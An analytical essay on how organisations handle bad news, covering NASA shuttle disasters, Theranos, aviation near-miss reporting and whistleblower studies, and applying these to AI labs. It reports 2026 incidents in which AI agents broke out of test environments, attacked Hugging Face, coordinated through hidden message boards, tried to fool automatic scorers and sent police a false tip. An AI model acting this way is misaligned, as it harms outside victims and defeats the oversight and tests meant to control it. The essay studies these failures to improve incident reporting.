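The model depends on people's beliefs shifting towards what they would like to be true. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), one of the best tests of this outside the laboratory, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare to argue for or against a motion, and the organisers assigned the sides at random. Any difference in belief between the two sides, beyond chance, must therefore have come from the assignment.

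Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, debaters judged whether more than 35% of British people in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. They could win money for accurate answers. Even so, the two sides' answers differed by about 7 percentage points, on average, in the direction that suited their case. The sides also differed by about 6 points in how likely they thought the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. They did not clearly differ in how they divided money between charities.

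The gaps between the two sides were about the same size after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on beliefs about the facts. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about which side had the stronger case. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and apparently failed to allow for this when they judged the evidence.

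These effects are only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, and a 7-point gap is far short of delusion. But the debaters had no stake in the motion beyond winning, and had held their position for only 15 minutes. A lab employee may spend years explaining to recruits, journalists and relatives why the lab's strategy is right. This could have a larger effect, although the employee probably chose the lab because they already agreed with its strategy.

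*Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) directly tested whether denial spreads from one person to another, which the debating experiment did not. The 465 participants, at the University of Nottingham, were in groups of about 27. Each group faced the possibility of having to listen to a series of distressing screams at the end of the session. Participants could find out straight away whether the screams were coming, or wait until the time came. Each person who chose to find out made any screams slightly quieter for the whole group, so staying ignorant harmed everyone.

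The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier session had avoided finding out, and told others that 20% had. In the first case, 33% of participants avoided the information, compared with 24% in the second. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it grew when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Participants who expected more avoidance also thought they would feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but not if they learned that there would be none. Bénabou's explanation predicts this pattern, whereas conformity alone would not obviously explain why only the bad news would feel worse.

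Responses varied a lot around the average. When the researchers asked participants whether they would avoid the information at each possible share of avoiders in the group, about 42% always wanted to know and 9% never did. Around 20% avoided the information only if enough others did, and another 20% avoided it only if few enough others did. Whether avoidance spreads therefore depends on who is in the group. In simulated groups where everyone else followed the others, raising the share who never want to know from 10% to 20% raised the typical share of avoiders from 22% to 100%. People who did the opposite of the others never all ended up avoiding the information. Nobody knows which type is more common at AI labs, or whether people who join for the mission are more likely to follow the others.

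The best evidence that employees believe what they say comes from how they spend their own money. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble in which managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. People who were only feigning optimism at work would have had no reason to do this. However, the study doesn't show that the managers got their optimism from colleagues. After NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, the official finding was that optimistic thinking had undermined the agency's decisions, but this doesn't show that the optimism came from colleagues either.

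### Mixed support for groupthink theory

Bénabou took the word "groupthink" from the psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced his theory in the early 1970s. Janis studied disastrous decisions, such as President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and identified eight symptoms of groupthink, including belief in the group's own morality, pressure on dissenters and self-censorship. Janis thought the most important cause was cohesion, meaning how strongly members are attached to the group.

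Janis's claim that cohesion encourages groupthink, which would make a unifying mission a danger in itself, is the part of his theory with the weakest support. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed case studies and 11 laboratory studies and found little connection between cohesion and groupthink. In some experiments, members of close groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones. An analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. There was some evidence of worse decisions in large groups whose members were united by liking one another, rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group, so a shared mission may be one of the safer ways to unite people.

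Leadership and procedure mattered more. Groups with directive leaders usually considered fewer facts or solutions, and groups without a methodical way of deciding tended to do worse. In one experiment, people held accountable for a decision argued more, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not of women. Some of the same researchers expected accountability to help less when a group is carried away by the chance of a great success, as an ambitious lab might be, than when it is afraid of failing.

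Esser concluded that research on groupthink had "not provided unambiguous validation" of the theory. Rose wrote in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes Janis himself as saying that an investigator should find practically all the symptoms, along with their causes and consequences, before calling something groupthink. Few of the disasters that people describe as groupthink have been examined this carefully.

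The experiments also show that a group can look united when its members are not. In one of the studies Esser reviewed, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less. These members were complying, whereas people in shared denial have persuaded themselves. An anonymous survey would reveal the doubts of people who are only complying, but it might find none among people in denial. In Bénabou's model, the bad news is brought back by someone who gains less from hoping or has different interests. For an AI lab, that could be an outside evaluator whose job and reputation don't depend on the next model being safe.

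## What happens to reports of failure

Someone who acknowledges bad news still has to get it to a person who can act on it. Suppose a tester at an AI lab notices that a model has accessed a website it shouldn't have been able to access. The tester has to decide that this matters and tell a manager. The manager has to pass the report on without softening "the model got out" to "we saw some unusual network traffic". Somebody with authority then has to stop the test, and if the model has harmed anyone outside the lab, the lab has to tell them.

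Reports of failure can be lost at several points. People may not notice a fault, may keep quiet about it, or may describe it so mildly that nobody worries. A manager may understand the report and overrule it, or the organisation may fix the problem and never publish it. Where reports usually disappear matters because an anonymous hotline would help a frightened tester but do nothing about a fault that nobody noticed. Official inquiries into two NASA disasters traced warnings almost hour by hour.

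### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA about this the evening before.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the argument. On a conference call, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put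 on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard that Thiokol had at first said no.

The engineers had warned about the fault, some of them months earlier. Their warning failed because managers overruled it and then didn't pass it on.

It also looked weaker that night than it really was. The two sides compared only flights with damaged O-rings, and since one of those had been a warm flight, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later looked at all 24 flights for which it had data. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

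C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is about 1 in 300. (Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the result look slightly stronger than it is.) Nobody had hidden the undamaged flights. They just hadn't seemed relevant to a discussion about damage.

### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules when they approved the launch, and that the problem was their compliance. She had begun her research believing that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

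The boosters' design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found some, studied it and decided that the joint still had enough margin to be safe. When they found more damage after later flights, they thought they already understood it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision was reasonable given the one before, and Thiokol's own engineers had agreed to them. By January 1986, NASA's managers could fairly ask what had changed since the company last called the joint safe.

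An experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, published in 2008, reproduced part of this process. Participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. They all got the same estimate of the danger, but some also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Knowing about the rover's earlier survival had made people more comfortable with the risk.

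The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers commission, found a similar complacency in NASA's figures. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

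The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* couldn't justify the managers' confidence. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so the engineers should have expected a long run of successes too. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two is about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 and roughly one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

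Feynman wasn't sure whether NASA's managers believed their own estimate of the risk. They might have been reassuring the politicians who funded them, or they might have been sincere, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. To expose the gap, he simply asked three engineers and their manager at one meeting to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers' answers were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, while the manager eventually settled on 1 in 100,000. A lab could do the same with its testers and executives before every launch.

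### Columbia and the burden of proof

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for more than two weeks, then broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, much as it had with the O-rings.

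Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), they tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, without success. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote but never sent an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded colleagues of the posters around NASA telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe.

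Other warnings reached managers in a softer form. Engineers estimated the damage with software based on debris tests, but the foam was about 640 times the size of a typical test piece. They disclosed this near the bottom of a slide with a reassuring title about the test data being conservative. Managers came away believing the wing was fine.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture for the accident as much as it blamed the foam. It found that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but during *Columbia*'s flight, managers wouldn't ask for pictures until engineers showed that the shuttle was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

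### Mission pride, schedule and money

Part of that culture was NASA's view of itself as a "perfect place" after its success with Apollo, a description the board took from the policy scholar Garry Brewer. People who believe they work in such a place have less reason to listen to outsiders or to wonder what they might be missing. The board also found that NASA had rejected or neglected much of the outside advice it received, and that many of the changes it made after *Challenger* hadn't lasted.

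Schedule and budget pressure provides a simpler explanation. Before *Challenger*, NASA was trying to work up to 24 flights a year. Before *Columbia*, it had promised to finish a core part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The shuttle programme had also lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade.

Schedule and money seem to explain more about *Challenger* than pride in space exploration does. Thiokol, a commercial supplier, changed its advice within an hour under pressure from its most important customer, and a supplier could do that without any such pride.

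*Columbia* is harder to judge. The shuttle was already in orbit, so asking for pictures would not have delayed its launch, and managers' failure to ask looks like a lack of curiosity. But they also had a reason to assume that the foam was harmless, because they knew that if it was dangerous, they would have to justify the next flight, with the space station deadline approaching. Pride may have made that assumption easier.

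In the 1960s NASA was just as proud and had far more money, but it still lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 launch-pad fire. This suggests that budget cuts alone were not to blame, though Apollo also had a deadline. Neither inquiry compared NASA with an agency that had the same deadlines but a humbler view of itself.

### Theranos

Sacred language was much more explicit at Theranos, a company that claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou reports that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told staff she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe should leave.

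The technology didn't work as Holmes claimed, and Theranos ran many of its tests on modified machines from other companies. Some laboratory staff noticed the results were unreliable and told their superiors, who dismissed their concerns. One of them, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators in 2015. Inspectors then found problems serious enough to endanger patients, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own device. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges involving patients.

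Fraud explains most of this without reference to religion. An executive who has lied to investors has an obvious reason to hide a bad test result. Enron, an energy company, hid its losses even though it didn't claim to save lives. Secrecy explains much of the rest. Theranos kept its teams apart, so few people could see the whole problem, and used confidentiality agreements and lawyers to keep those people quiet. People who saw the bad results often understood what they meant, so the talk of religion hadn't stopped them from recognising the problem.

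Theranos's mission language may still have encouraged doubters to leave and made the remaining staff look unanimous. It may also have attracted investors and board members who never saw the laboratory. But Theranos is a poor guide to a lab whose leaders are sincere, because sincere leaders want to know whether their product works. Serious failures can also happen without managers lying to anyone, as when NASA lost two shuttles.

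### Why more reports can be a good sign

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital nursing units with better leadership and closer teamwork tended to have more detected medication errors. She had set out to show that better teams make fewer. The study covered eight units in two hospitals, and some units had roughly ten times as many detected errors as others.

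Edmondson suspected that the good teams were more willing to talk about mistakes, not that they made more of them. A research assistant who knew nothing about the error rates or her earlier survey visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff could discuss mistakes. The ranking closely matched the number of detected errors, with more errors detected in the more open units. In the less open units, nurses described managers who blamed people and made them feel like children on trial.

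The study covered only eight units and couldn't measure errors that nobody detected. But a unit can make fewer errors than another and still record more, if its staff detect a larger share of them. For example, if frightened staff make 100 errors and detect 20% of them, they will record 20. If staff in a more open unit make 50 errors and detect 80%, they will record 40, and their unit will look twice as dangerous even though they made half as many errors.

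An outside audit can help separate the two numbers. Suppose staff report 40 faults in a month, and auditors searching independently find 30, of which staff had already reported 24, or 80%. If staff reported the same share of all faults, there were about 50 in total. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same kinds of fault, which is likely when they use the same tools.

The number of incidents an AI lab discloses therefore doesn't show by itself how careless or honest the lab is. A lab that discloses ten incidents may have had more of them than a lab that discloses none, or it may just have reported more of those it had.

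### How aviation protects people who report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

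The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace can send NASA a report with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Analysts may call to ask what happened. They then return the strip, date-stamped as proof of reporting, and remove identifying details before adding the case to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation, but it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it applies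 only if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has no recent record of violations.

Pilots report mistakes to a different organisation from the one that penalises pilots, which deals with the conflict between punishment and learning. As a result, some careless pilots escape a penalty. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report.

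NASA set up a similar system for its own staff after *Challenger*. It did not prevent the loss of *Columbia*, where managers had to be persuaded to act on a concern within days. Confidential reporting works best for faults that will recur, and it does little when managers have already heard a warning but have not acted on it.

### How OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May. An agent had been using an improvised message board, and some agents had reached the internet without permission.

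A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on July 4, a security team fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the board was, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had built a new board.

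People noticed the warnings at least twice, but what they knew didn't reach the people deciding whether to resume. From OpenAI's account, the cause seems to have been the ordinary difficulty of combining information from several busy teams, which Vaughan also found at NASA. The account doesn't suggest that anyone was afraid to speak or thought the mission too important to interrupt.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

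That first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of an alert on July 19, but the announcement did not mention the signs in May and June, which the company may not yet have connected. In August, the company's technical report said that these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, published the same day, said "should have".

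OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to prove that a test is dangerous before stopping it, which puts the burden of proof back where the *Columbia* board wanted it.

A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, staff may have got used to agents breaking rules, as NASA got used to damaged O-rings. One anonymous remark can't establish that, but it is a good reason to ask what the on-call staff had seen before June 27.

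### What METR could and couldn't examine

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. They counted roughly 700 agents, compared with earlier assumptions of one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer.

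In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the organisation set out its terms. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, without payment from the company, and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. METR said that, apart from exceptions it listed, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It praised the arrangement, which included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, as an excellent precedent. (One of OpenAI's contacts for the audit was among three safety staff it fired that autumn, for reasons the two sides dispute.)

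METR's audit did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's investigation process. METR could examine why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why people at OpenAI did not follow up on the warnings, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's account of how its staff behaved.

### Anthropic's search and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It began the review and stopped all cybersecurity tests on July 23, and found the incidents the next day. By the time it published, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

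The first account was too favourable. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its search had missed. Staff had found it while gathering transcripts for METR, so the prospect of an outside audit had already improved the company's own search. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had been biased towards believing this and reckless about the consequences. In July, it had also drawn some encouragement from its newest model, which stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so the original stop may have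 been luck. Anthropic blamed its overconfidence partly on wanting to disclose quickly.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some involving American government websites. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, a Claude model practising tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

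The table compares how long the incidents took to come to light.

| Incident | Happened | Lab found it | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic, police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

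Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police heard about it after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know for the first 72, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than prompter reporting. The other nine days are harder to excuse, since Anthropic had told the victims of its far more complicated July incidents within three days of finding them.

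Outside evaluators also need to report their own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed in August. In nine of the institute's 43 test runs, a Claude model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, but has since ended that practice.

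### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports on his article in The Atlantic, where he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought rushing from launch to launch left them unable to take enough care. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he saw the problem as cultural and thought new rules wouldn't be enough.

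OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests, which makes the reply somewhat more credible.

Most of these measures help the company catch errors sooner, so they improve trial and error without replacing it. Robinson objects that some errors will do too much damage before anyone can correct them. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because OpenAI found out about the attack a week after its peak. But the damage was limited, and the company learned from it.

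The nuclear industry also learned from its mistakes. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misread what was happening. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach the plants. Eighteen months later, the same combination of problems led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. American operators then set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants and share their experience. Labs could set up a similar institute before a serious accident happens. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a related system in which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

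### Whether a safety mission encourages disclosure

Anthropic could probably have kept some of its incidents quiet, because victims hadn't noticed and the false tip was in a spam folder. A company that exists to make AI safe has a reason to publish such failures anyway, because other labs can learn from them and staff who joined for the mission would be angry to discover a cover-up.

The timing suggests that the mission alone wasn't enough to prompt disclosure. Anthropic's earliest incident was in January, but the company only searched for such incidents after OpenAI's announcement in July. Axios reports that Meta, which emphasises safety much less, also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Once one lab had disclosed, the others had reason to fear that their own incidents would become public, and this could have prompted them to disclose regardless of their mission.

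A safety mission also makes some facts more embarrassing. Anthropic's July account reported too few incidents, explained them too kindly and gave its newest model too much credit. All three errors made the company look better. Three errors are too few to establish a bias, and Anthropic corrected them itself within six weeks, but they are what one would expect from people who sincerely believe their company is more careful than others. Bénabou's model of denial would predict such errors even if nobody intended to mislead.

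The mission may therefore make a lab more willing to admit that something happened but less willing to accept the worst explanation. Labs may also be more willing to report a model's misbehaviour than a manager's failure to act on an alert, because a misbehaving model supports their message that AI is dangerous and that the whole industry needs to take care. OpenAI, for example, called its incident a "warning shot" for the world. But this can't fully explain how labs report failures, because in July Anthropic at first blamed its own arrangements rather than its models, and OpenAI did admit that its staff had missed warnings.

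The *Challenger* inquiry questioned Mulloy in public about what he had told his superiors and why. In its six days at OpenAI, METR didn't cover the equivalent question of why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on June 27.

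## What happens to critics inside the organisation

An employee whose warning has had no effect can keep arguing, leave or give up. The economist Albert Hirschman called arguing "voice" and leaving "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people react when a firm, a party or a state gets worse. Lowenstein (2025) uses the example of an overcooked hamburger. A customer who complains to the waitress tells the restaurant exactly what is wrong, though the waitress may ignore the complaint. If the customer instead never comes back, the restaurant loses money, but the owner may not find out why.

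Hirschman's third term, loyalty, affects which response people choose. Voice takes time and effort, whereas Hirschman thought exit generally required no sacrifice unless the person was loyal. Loyal members put off leaving, which gives them a reason to argue for change. A mission should therefore produce a lot of internal criticism, because people who care about the goal won't leave at the first disappointment. Hirschman also thought that voice could turn from a burden into a benefit. Someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may find an argument about safety the most worthwhile part of the week. But loyalty can also keep people quiet, especially at work, where the person hearing the complaint often decides who gets promoted.

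### How departures weaken the critics who stay

One of Hirschman's examples is a state school that is getting worse. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what has gone wrong.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety remained. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

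Some invented percentages show why it matters who leaves. Suppose each of 30 people has an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular problem and raising it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

With 16 people, the chance that someone raises the problem falls to 56%. Suppose the 14 who left were the outspoken ones, each with an 8% chance of raising it, and the 16 who stayed each have a 2% chance. The full team would have had about a 77% chance of raising the problem, but the remaining staff would have only a 28% chance. The lab would still have more than half its safety staff, and managers might be pleased to receive so few complaints.

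### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the report. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that people deciding whether to blow the whistle weigh fairness (applying the same rules to everyone) against loyalty to their group. They tested the idea in five studies on Mechanical Turk.

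In the first study, 83 people answered questions about which value mattered more to them, then said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness first were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness to report.

The next two studies tried to change people's priorities. Participants wrote short essays arguing either that fairness is more important than loyalty or the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. In the first experiment,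 willingness to report a family member averaged 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays, while the averages for a stranger were 5.48 and 5.37.

Another 135 people recalled an occasion when they had reported someone or decided not to. Those who had reported said that fairness had influenced them more than loyalty, and those who had kept quiet said the opposite. This evidence is weaker because people tend to find respectable reasons afterwards for what they did.

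The final study came closest to real whistleblowing. The 157 participants wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw a shoddy piece of work, supposedly by the previous worker. They then rated whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. The fairness group judged the worker more harshly, averaging 4.36 out of 7 against 3.72 for the loyalty group, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. A random member of the fairness group would be harsher than a random member of the loyalty group about 60% of the time.

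These participants were reporting a stranger and had nothing to lose. The experiments also had no group that wrote about a neutral subject, so they can't show whether fairness encourages reporting or loyalty discourages it.

*Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) reports two later experiments that used the same method with similar essays, analysing responses from 393 and 192 people. Neither found a significant overall difference between the fairness and loyalty groups. In the second experiment, the effect depended on when the shoddy work had supposedly happened. If it was 24 hours earlier, the fairness group was clearly more willing to report it (5.41 compared with 4.44). If it was 12 months earlier, the loyalty group was slightly more willing, though that difference could easily be chance.

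### A survey of American federal employees

The best evidence about actual whistleblowing comes from a 2010 survey of 42,020 US government employees. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, compared 1,764 people who had reported illegal or wasteful activity they saw in the past year with 1,312 who had seen such activity and told nobody. Most cases involved waste, such as a badly managed programme, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety.

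Of 14 factors, concern for other people had the strongest link with reporting. Each extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds of having reported by 32%, while each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, lowered them by 12%. In this group, 57% reported what they saw. An extra point of concern for others would raise that to about 64%, and an extra point of concern about loyalty would lower it to about 54%.

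Fear of reprisal made people less likely to say they would report a hypothetical offence, but it had no detectable link with whether they had reported a real one. People were less likely to have reported a real offence if they worried that they lacked proof or that it wasn't serious enough. A lab that wants more reports might therefore do better to tell staff that it welcomes concerns they are unsure about than to repeat its promise not to punish them.

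Whistleblowers answered the survey after the event, when they had a reason to describe themselves as public-spirited. The loyalty result is also fragile, because it became only marginally significant after adjustment for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing. Some of the loyalty questions measured worry more than devotion, such as worry that a report would get someone in trouble.

The survey scored employees as highly concerned for others if public service was important to them and they were prepared to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Dungan and colleagues note that willingness to make sacrifices could also reflect loyalty to the agency, but they kept it in the measure because it correlated with the answers about serving the public. In these agencies, then, commitment to a public purpose was associated with more reporting.

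Most whistleblowers reported only within their agency. Of the 1,764, only 359 went to an outside body such as Congress, the police or the press, and 272 of those had also reported internally. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who had been taught how to report, were more likely to use internal channels alone.

### When criticism looks like betrayal, and when it is a duty

A researcher who calls a lab's work reckless also implies a criticism of every colleague who keeps doing it, whereas a programmer who calls an accounting product bad has criticised only the product. Colleagues who think of the lab's work as a moral duty may hear that they are bad people, and it is easier for them to decide that the critic is self-righteous or disloyal than to reconsider several years of their own work. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review earlier studies in which people who had behaved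 questionably disparaged those who spoke out against that behaviour.

If a lab's mission language equates its success with the public good, colleagues can see a critic who slows the lab down as harming humanity, and resent the critic for it.

The same language can also make criticism a duty, because a mission to benefit everyone gives employees somebody besides the company to be loyal to. Sophie Zhang, who exposed political manipulation on Facebook in 2020 after the company fired her, said she had been caught between loyalty to the company and "loyalties to the world as a whole". Van Houwelingen and colleagues argue that many whistleblowers face this conflict, and that thinking more abstractly draws a loyal person towards the larger group.

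Their evidence for this is limited. In a third study, of about 350 people, those who thought more abstractly identified slightly more with all humanity. But identifying with humanity barely correlated with approving of whistleblowing overall (0.06), and the link they propose applies only to people who value loyalty highly. Naming humanity in a mission statement probably won't produce whistleblowers by itself. In a newspaper article about their experiments, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) suggested that organisations that want whistleblowers should emphasise fairness in mission statements and codes of ethics. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the experiments read a mission statement.

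### Four cases at AI labs

Criticism from inside the labs has taken several forms since 2024.

| Critics | What they said | To whom | Cost to them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" signatories, June 2024 | Staff must be free to warn about risks | AI companies, in public | Possible loss of shares or future jobs | OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms; lawmakers later took up some demands |
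| More than 1,300 lab employees, July 2026 | The industry needs ways to slow down | The public | Low for each person, because so many signed | Some training pauses and public support for pacing |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Labs are gambling with people's lives | The public | Anthropic shares due in two months | Senior colleagues agreed about the danger |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Their dismissals threaten open debate and outside audits | OpenAI's oversight bodies, then the public | They had already lost their jobs | OpenAI defended the dismissals |

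### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

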